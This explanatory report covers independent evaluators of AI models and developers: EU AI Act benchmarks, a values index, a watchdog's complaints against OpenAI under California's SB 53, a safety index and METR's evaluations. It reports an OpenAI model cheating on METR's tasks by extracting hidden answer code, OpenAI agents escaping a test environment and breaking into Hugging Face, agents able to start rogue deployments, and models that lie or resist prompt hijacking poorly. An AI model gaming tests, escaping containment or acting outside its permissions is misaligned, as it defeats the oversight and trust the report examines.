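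Guldimann and colleagues weighted the principles equally because the Act does not rank its requirements. Equal weighting is a reasonable way to summarise a set of tests, but legal duties don't offset one another, so a provider that fails to mark synthetic text cannot make up for it with polite output.

The researchers concluded that none of the twelve models fully complied, mainly because developers disclosed too little about training, and that no score could determine whether a model complied until official standards existed. Press coverage gave more prominence to the average scores. The Star's *Exclusive-EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls* (2024) reported that models from five large developers had averaged 0.75 or above. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* points out that there is no pass mark, so these averages should not be read as a pass.

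### The DeepSeek test and the rebuilt suite

In February 2025 LatticeFlow AI ran COMPL-AI on two small "distilled" models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek had made them by training existing small models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to imitate its large R1 model. According to LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models* (2025), the two models ranked last on the leaderboard for cybersecurity and below average for bias, but did well on toxicity.

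DeepSeek's models were very weak in cybersecurity. ITPro's *Looking to use DeepSeek R1 in the EU?* reports that the Meta-based model scored 0.15 for resisting prompts that hijack its task or extract its confidential instructions, compared with 0.43 for the much larger Llama 2 70B. Size does not explain all of the gap, since Mistral's 7B model, slightly smaller than DeepSeek's, scored 0.31 on the same benchmark in 2024. The DeepSeek models also did worse than the Meta and Alibaba models they were built from, so DeepSeek's additional training probably accounts for some of the weakness.

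It is weaker evidence of a "compliance gap". By COMPL-AI's own mapping, the Act's cybersecurity duties apply to high-risk systems and to general-purpose models with systemic risk. A small model that anyone can download is unlikely to fall into either category until somebody builds it into, say, a recruitment tool. LatticeFlow AI also did not test the full R1 model, although INSAIT announced the results as regulatory flaws "in DeepSeek".

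By March 2026, ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI were rebuilding the suite. They want harder benchmarks for the latest models and plan to cover the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, according to the project's code page, *COMPL-AI*. The new version runs on Inspect, which Aithos also used. Its list of benchmarks no longer includes the tests for privacy, copyright and watermarks, on which nearly all models had received the same score. The partners warn against comparing old scores with new ones, so COMPL-AI cannot yet show whether models have improved since 2024.

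### The EuroSafeAI index

EuroSafeAI, a Swiss non-profit led by University of Toronto assistant professor Zhijing Jin, applies a similar idea to political values. Its *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) ranks models on respect for human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and refusal to help with social harms such as propaganda. EuroSafeAI says it derived these four dimensions from the AI Act, the case law of the European Court of Human Rights and its own protocols. Unlike COMPL-AI, it does not link each score to an article of the Act. The Act aims to protect fundamental rights and democracy, but none of its articles sets out what a model must say about authoritarian leaders or the past.

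In the June 2026 version, 17 models scored between 60 and 81. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first and was the only model above 80. EuroSafeAI labels the figures preliminary. The text describes four equally weighted dimensions, but the table gives only three scores per model, omitting historical accuracy. EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026) for DeepSeek V4 Flash lists that dimension as "undefined", gives the total as "NaN / 100" ("not a number") and rates the model Poor. The ranking gives the same model 71 and a grade of Good.

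The missing dimension, historical accuracy, had a large effect on the April ranking. EuroSafeAI gave eight of fourteen models less than 3 out of 100 for it and five of the others 79 or more. GPT-5.2 got 79, while its close relative GPT-5-Codex got 2. This split looks more like a fault in the test or the marking than a real difference in how the models treat history. Without the historical accuracy score, the Chinese model GLM-5 would have scored 84 instead of 63, almost level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 85. A certificate with a grade and an identification number encourages companies to show it to customers, but these scores are not yet reliable enough for that.

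The human rights dimension has the best-documented method. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and translated them into seven more languages. Models commented on each restriction, and GPT-4.1 rated the comments from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement). Most models endorsed restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English, which matters for a European index that might otherwise test only in English. European human rights law lets governments limit many rights when this is necessary and proportionate, for instance by closing roads during a flood, so a low rating is not always the legally correct one. The models were more accepting of restrictions after natural disasters.

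### Why pressure changes the score

The research behind EuroSafeAI's index also helps to explain the gap between benchmark scores and LARA's compliance rates. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), which appears to be the basis for the index's historical dimension, covers 500 contested events from 45 countries. It found revisionist answers in 10.6% to 31.6% of cases with neutral prompts, depending on the model, and in 80.7% to 96.9% when the researchers explicitly instructed the models to give a revisionist account. As accuracy scores out of 100, those ranges are 68–89 and 3–19. Although the subject was the same, the first range resembles a COMPL-AI result and the second is close to the bottom of LARA's table.

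Samway and colleagues found something similar when they told models to act as staunch defenders of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the average rating differed between the two roles by 3.1 points out of a possible 4. When told to defend government authority, Google's Gemma 3 27B, normally among the models most opposed to restrictions, endorsed nearly all of them, while Claude Sonnet 4 still rejected most.

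EuroSafeAI's social harm dimension is a less demanding test. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) contains 585 requests, nearly all openly harmful, such as one for a plan to sabotage a rival political party from the inside. Developers train models to refuse requests like these, and 15 of the 17 models in the June index scored 87 or more. LARA's agents faced harder requests, in which the unlawful step was part of an ordinary office task.

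A model could get full marks on COMPL-AI's test of Article 50 and fail LARA's every time. In COMPL-AI's test, someone asks the model whether it is human and nobody wants it to lie, whereas in LARA's, an executive tells the assistant to hide that it is an AI. The scoring widens the gap between results, because benchmark averages include easy tests while Aithos chose only scenarios in which the model had to refuse. COMPL-AI does not test the Article 5 bans, which account for four of LARA's ten scenarios.

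Benchmarks are most useful to a regulator for comparison, because they are easy to repeat and every model gets the same questions. They can show, for example, that an update has made a model easier to hijack. A score of 0.84 does not mean that a model complies with 84% of the Act. The Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to run standardised evaluations, so the AI Office could ask for such results. An authority investigating a complaint about a sales agent would learn more from a simulation of that agent with its actual instructions.

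### Who gains, and what the Commission said

LatticeFlow AI sells software and services for checking AI systems. Three of COMPL-AI's twelve authors worked there, including its chief executive, Petar Tsankov, and the public leaderboard is on the company's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The company has since built products on the work. LatticeFlow AI's *LatticeFlow Launches AI Insights* advertises a model evaluation service for businesses that draws on experience from building COMPL-AI. In April 2026 the company launched AI Atlas, a free registry of tests for the Act's Article 15 and other rules, which connects to its commercial platform (LatticeFlow AI, 2026).

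The company therefore gains if businesses believe that the Act is demanding and that software can measure compliance with it. In its DeepSeek announcement, it went straight from the models' failings to the need for technical evaluations. There is no sign that anyone adjusted a score, and sceptics can rerun the tests because the code is open. The commercial interest is more likely to influence which models the company tests and how it words the headline.

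EuroSafeAI has no product to sell, and it doesn't list its funders. It does list collaborators, including ETH Zurich, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the UK AI Security Institute. EuroSafeAI's *Join Our Mission* also mentions active collaboration with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but doesn't describe it. Google's models scored 67 to 73 in the index, with no obvious sign of favouritism. For the human rights study, Samway and colleagues acknowledge money from the German research ministry and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder. They also used resources that came in part from Canadian public bodies and companies that sponsor Toronto's Vector Institute.

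Neither project has any authority to interpret the Act. Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that they have no affiliation with an EU institution. In INSAIT's launch announcement (2024), Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed COMPL-AI as a "first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements", but he did not endorse its scores or its interpretation of any article.

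INSAIT suggested that the groups drafting the Code of Practice could use the mapping as a starting point. No public record shows whether they did, and LatticeFlow AI's announcement of AI Atlas, which promotes COMPL-AI as the first framework of its kind, mentions no use by officials. The OECD lists the tool in its catalogue, and the developers announced it on a forum hosted by the Commission, but neither shows that a regulator has relied on it. The only visible influence is that of the Code on COMPL-AI, whose developers are now adapting their benchmarks to the finished text.

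## The Midas Project and OpenAI: a complaint under California's frontier AI law

The Midas Project, an American watchdog non-profit, compares AI companies' safety policies with what they publish when they release a model. Aithos, COMPL-AI and EuroSafeAI question the models themselves. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's law on frontier AI (the most powerful models) by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards the company had promised. It made the accusation publicly rather than in court because only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

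### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. He had vetoed a broader bill the year before. Staff of a California State Assembly committee described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four duties. A developer must publish a safety framework, publish a report before offering a new frontier model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The framework duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion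 in damage.

The law largely lets a company decide what to put in its framework, but requires the company to follow it and not to mislead the public about whether it has. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

### One line in a table

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates models as "High" or "Critical" for their dangerous abilities in three areas, including cybersecurity, and lists safeguards for each rating. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, these include safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment".

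Misalignment here means a model working against its makers' intentions, for instance by sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. If staff throughout OpenAI use a model that is good at hacking and it is misaligned, it might disable the systems that monitor it. The line therefore concerns use inside OpenAI, although news reports described the dispute as being about the public release.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) the same day. The company treated the model as High in cybersecurity, the first it had placed in that category. OpenAI was not certain that the model belonged there, but took the cautious view because the model had passed the threshold on all three hacking tests. The company also disclosed that it monitored internal use of Codex only after the fact, and that this was not adequate for the formal safeguards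 report on internal use.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had violated SB 53, which requires a company to follow its framework. According to Midas, OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards, and the system card showed that OpenAI did not have them.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI disagreed about what the line meant. In a note in the system card, it called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a High rating in cybersecurity occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*) that indirect tests and internal experts had found no such ability in the model, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

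The framework uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risk, not in the one that lists the safeguards. A separate table already proposes a misalignment report for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any area. Under OpenAI's interpretation, the cybersecurity line adds little to that general rule. The equivalent list for biological and chemical risks has no such line, which suggests that whoever wrote the table wanted to treat models capable of hacking more strictly.

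OpenAI can point out that the safeguards column is headed "guidelines", and that the neighbouring column explains the danger partly in terms of autonomy. But ten months earlier, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked developers' safety practices, had interpreted the line as Midas did, though he added "probably". Midas's reading of the text is better, but a judge might still consider OpenAI's reasonable.

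Even on OpenAI's interpretation, the company had little evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for this. It treated autonomy as absent after failing to find it, even though it had rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. The system card also reports that US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. Those testers were experts using the model as a tool, so this does not prove that it could run an attack alone, but it makes OpenAI's assumption harder to defend.

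### How far the documents go

OpenAI's own publications establish most of the facts Midas needed, including the High rating and the inadequate monitoring. They also make large-scale internal use likely, since the company described its monitoring system as covering all internal Codex use with standard tools. They don't show how many employees used GPT-5.3-Codex, or what protections OpenAI left out of the system card. The attorney general could demand usage logs and minutes, which a watchdog has no power to do.

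The complaint's weakest step is the legal one, because SB 53 binds a company to the document that serves as its "frontier AI framework", and it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework had that status in February. Three months later OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its framework under SB 53. In February Nolan described the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding, but in July described the framework as voluntary.

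If the Preparedness Framework did not have legal force in February, Midas had found a broken promise but not a breach of the duty to follow the framework. OpenAI would then have needed another published framework from January onwards to avoid a different breach. In the replies that Nolan reported, OpenAI argued about the wording and did not claim that the document lacked legal force. The documents make a strong case that OpenAI departed from its policy as written, and a plausible but incomplete case that it broke the law.

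This kind of accusation also depends on the company having promised something precise. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for Midas, gives a clearer example from 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI had set a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released one that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the rule did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher also says Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework for SB 53 and kept its more detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own commitments gives them a reason to make those commitments vague.

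### A second accusation

In September 2026 Midas accused OpenAI of at least three more violations, as Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI's new framework sorts risks, including loss of control of a model, into tiers, but the company had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had published assessments under the Preparedness Framework, but Midas pointed out that these do not cover loss of control.

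This accusation avoids the main weakness of the first because the document's legal status is no longer in doubt. SB 53 also requires a large developer to summarise, in its report on each new model, the risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. OpenAI should therefore have reported the results of any assessment it made of loss of control, and if it made none, it has to explain how it followed its framework.

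OpenAI's best defence is again its wording. It promised to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has defined no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks in the framework, so a missing tier there is hard to call a violation.

### What the authorities did

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public.

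In July 2026, two newer OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quotes Midas' founder, Tyler Johnston, who connected the attack with his February warning. He argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, so the safeguards were now required even under OpenAI's interpretation. That is a fair point about the newer models, but it does not settle whether OpenAI broke its promise over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was not involved in the attack.

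The attack had not triggered any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. Midas made a similar argument, but there is no sign that its analysis prompted the suit.

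The complaint also shows how much information is not public. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says he received mostly public information and redacted messages, even with subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence).

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, and four other non-profits have tried a different way around that limit. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Midas is not a plaintiff.

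### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, OpenAI had itself subpoenaed non-profits that criticised it. It was seeking evidence for its defence against a lawsuit by Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, who wanted to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. NBC News reported in October 2025 that at least seven non-profits had received subpoenas. They included Midas and Encode, an advocacy group that the California Legislature lists as one of the three sponsors of SB 53.

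Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had delivered the subpoena to his home at dinner time, while the legislature was still debating SB 53. It demanded his private communications about the bill, along with information about Musk and Encode's funding. Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist, congressional office and former employee Midas had spoken to about the company's restructuring. Both men denied that Musk funded their groups, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics.

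Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief in support of Musk without fully disclosing who funded it, and that OpenAI was entitled to ask why. Joshua Achiam, one of OpenAI's senior staff, publicly expressed discomfort with the company's conduct, writing that "this doesn't seem great".

It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask whether Musk was funding Encode or Midas. He was suing OpenAI while running a competitor, and money from him would have been relevant to a court weighing Encode's brief. But OpenAI did not need Encode's messages about a state bill, or a list of Midas' contacts among journalists, to answer that question. OpenAI had its own interest in the bill. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), the company set out its position on state AI law.

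Answering such a subpoena takes money and time, even if a group with a handful of staff wins every argument. OpenAI can't punish Midas by withdrawing access, because Midas doesn't need any, but a lawsuit gives the company another way to put pressure on it. The subpoenas did not silence Midas, which made its first SB 53 accusation about four months after they became public.

### The AI Safety Index

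The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, also judges companies mostly from documents, but it gives them school grades instead of accusing them of particular violations. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared in July and covers evidence up to 3 June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

The institute assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could threaten humanity), governance, and information sharing. Its staff collect system cards, policies, news reports and other groups' benchmark results. They also send the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. One survey question is whether a company's outside evaluators have financial ties to it.

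Seven experts then grade the companies in the areas they each know best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator counts. The institute averages their grades within each area, then averages the six area grades, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
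| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Small differences in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI missed another C+ by 0.02 points, and xAI got an F, 0.05 points short of a D-. No company scored higher than a D+ on existential safety.

The institute gave the graders a summary of SB 53 and other rules as background but told them that it was not a marking scheme, so a grade in the index is not a finding about the law. Still, the institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using a model internally before, rather than after, broad internal use, which overlaps with Midas' complaint. OpenAI nevertheless came first in risk assessment, mainly because it runs many kinds of tests and involves outside testers.

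The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume they are telling the truth. A company that writes well about its safety work may therefore score better than one that does the work but publishes little about it.

### Whether campaigners can grade fairly

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict limits on AI. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute marks companies partly on whether they support its own campaign, since one of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the 2025 statement. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

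It responds to doubts about impartiality by saying that outside experts assign the grades. It says it chose them for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", applied the same search methods to every company, and published the evidence. It also concedes that the graders' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

Most of the graders are academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager of Oxford. One grader, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, received a subpoena from OpenAI and, through Calvin, publicly disputed OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex. She may have graded OpenAI fairly, but she can be described as free of conflicts only if non-financial ones are ignored.

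In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million, by far its largest known gift. Musk gave $10 million in 2015, yet his company xAI received an F. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021, and Anthropic ranked first. The experts also harshly criticised Anthropic, particularly for its military work and its retreat from a promise to pause development, so there is no obvious favouritism, but readers of the ranking should still know about the connection.

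The published grades allow a rough test of how much the institute's politics matter. Its priorities are most visible in two areas, existential safety and information sharing. If it dropped both, the top four companies would stay in the same order. If it dropped existential safety alone, Anthropic would rise to B- and OpenAI to C+. The institute's views therefore affect the industry's grades more than the ranking of the leading companies.

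That matters because the press reports the overall verdict as well as the ranking. AFP's report, published in Digital Journal as *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), opened with Anthropic's first place and the industry's failure to deal with "existential" threats. A campaigning group can rank companies fairly on what they publish, but its pass mark reflects the policy it wants. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential. If it released them without names, readers could at least see whether one or two severe graders had lowered a company's grade.

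## METR: free access from developers, money from donors

The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute judge AI companies mostly by what the companies publish. METR, a Californian non-profit whose name stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, also tests unreleased models and reads internal documents, with developers' permission. It takes no payment from developers, but it depends on them for access, and in much of this work they have been able to stop it from publishing what it learned.

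METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It does not test models against statutes, so it does not conclude that a company has broken the law. But its reports are relevant to the companies' own safety policies, which California now requires large developers to follow.

### From ARC Evals to METR

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. In March 2023 the team reported on its tests of whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could obtain money and computing power and copy themselves without human help. According to METR's list of announcements, *Updates*, the team said in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and took its present name that December. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, so from the start METR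 has had staff ties to the companies it evaluates.

METR later wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, correcting the many people who had taken its 2023 work for an audit. It described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations, all of them under non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). METR had no duty to report its findings outside the companies, and even if it had found something alarming, it would have needed the developer's permission to warn anyone else. The companies had made no formal commitment to take the results into account when deciding on release, and METR lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs.

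### Who pays

METR relies mainly on donations. It states on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments.

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others have given METR access to models, along with free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using a model. METR calls the free tokens "significant" but does not say how much they are worth. It uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so if a developer stopped providing them, METR's running costs would rise even if no evaluation was under way.

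METR received its first large institutional grant in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, and the UK's AI Security Institute. It has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European Commission's AI Office.

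Some of these donors have money in AI companies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive behind Schmidt Sciences, also invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Jane Street has bought shares in the company. A METR report that badly damaged Anthropic would cost some of METR's supporters money. There is no sign that any of them has tried to influence a report, and one donor among so many would not have much leverage if it did.

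METR now cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies, or at their direction. In an earlier forum post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. She cited this, along with free model access, as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. The ban, as described in METR's public funding summary, does not extend to investors.

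Bass (2026) made a much harsher accusation on X, writing that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". He argues that Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and finances the network of organisations that supports METR. The payroll claim contradicts METR's statement that it takes no company money, and Bass offers no evidence of a payment from Anthropic. METR does not name Good Ventures among its donors, but it does name pooled funds without naming their contributors, so an outsider can't trace all of the money.

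METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in the relevant report. It also has six levels of confidentiality, from public to closely restricted. These apply to information about its funding and its relationships with developers, as well as to the developers' secrets (METR, 2026).

### GPT-5.6 Sol: a report that needed OpenAI's approval

In June 2026 METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risks.

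METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model's estimated success rate is 50%. To find it, METR gives the model software tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person needs, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November.

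With GPT-5.6 Sol the measurement broke down because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
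| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI itself had supplied.

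METR (2026) said in an opening note on independence that it had worked under an NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would cover only confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

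OpenAI had already required the same kind of approval for the GPT-5 report. Sato, a METR employee, later listed some of what that report left out, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. He said none of the cuts affected the conclusions. The disclosure is useful, but readers cannot verify his claim because they cannot compare the two versions.

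METR's most debatable judgement in the Sol report was that the model's open misbehaviour was reassuring. OpenAI had detected the incidents and told METR about them, so METR thought OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. The following month, escaped OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. METR had written about detecting bad tendencies rather than containing agents, so the attack does not refute its judgement, but it shows how little protection detection gives if containment fails.

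In September METR published a summary of another pre-release evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. METR lists fifteen such model reports since 2023 and marks twelve as partnerships with the developer. The three done without company involvement all cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Anyone can download those models, so METR needs no permission to test them. But it has no comparable record of testing an American developer's model without the developer's cooperation.

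### Reviewing Anthropic's case that the risk was low

METR also reviews risk assessments that developers write about themselves. In the first of these reviews, METR (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and agreed with it. In March 2026 it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) noted that Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy of that report.

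The third review, in May 2026, was more critical. It covered a section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. The danger is that an AI model could do scientific work by itself and so speed up the development of weapons or of more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of one of the company's entry-level researchers. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research of any kind was very low.

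Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's tests of this ability for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%. A unanimous "unlikely" could therefore mean that every employee put the chance at 40%.

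Five employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that this was a miscount, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also warned that following up only with people who had given worrying answers could bias the result, although it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them.

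METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Ruling out full automation was not enough, because progress could still accelerate dangerously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research.

METR (2026) judged that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish the report's conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed on this evidence alone. It nevertheless accepted that the risk was very low, because of its own test results and because customers had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

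An appendix to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* sets out the terms of the review. METR and Anthropic had a mutual NDA. Anthropic could redact sensitive material, and METR could say whether it had. Because the process was a pilot, Anthropic could also veto publication. It made no redactions and allowed the criticism to be published. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never been published. METR wants future agreements to let the developer redact material but not veto publication.

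Anthropic saw a draft list of METR's objections in March and a draft of the review in April. METR then published two versions of the review, one about the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make the corrections METR expected, including to the survey result. This is one of the few cases where an outside evaluator's criticism visibly affected a developer's safety document. The criticism did not affect the release of Opus 4.6, which was already on sale.

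### Four developers at once

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR carried out a broader assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

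Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, along with unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) says it helped METR negotiate the agreements.

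METR controlled the text, but the companies kept considerable power over what went into it. Any company could leave before approving the use of its information, and the public would not be told. Readers would therefore not know if a fifth company had started the process and left because it disliked its private report. Companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

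METR was unusually frank about how its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement. It challenged redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR acknowledged that its relationships with the companies were part of the reason, though a careful author might have dropped such claims anyway.

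METR sounded more confident when writing to its donors. Its *Progress Report* (2026) calls the assessment the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date and highlights its "unprecedented access", but omits the caveats about silent exits and redactions.

The terms have not improved steadily, as a comparison in order of publication shows.

| Work | What METR received | The developer's power over publication |
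|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, March 2023 | Limited access to the models | METR had no right to disclose its findings |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report, May 2026 | Unpublished evidence and answers to questions | Redaction and a general veto, neither used |
| Assessment of four developers, May 2026 | The best internal models and internal information | Approval of non-public facts and a silent exit, but no approval of the text |
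| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its raw reasoning and a questionnaire | Review and approval of the report |

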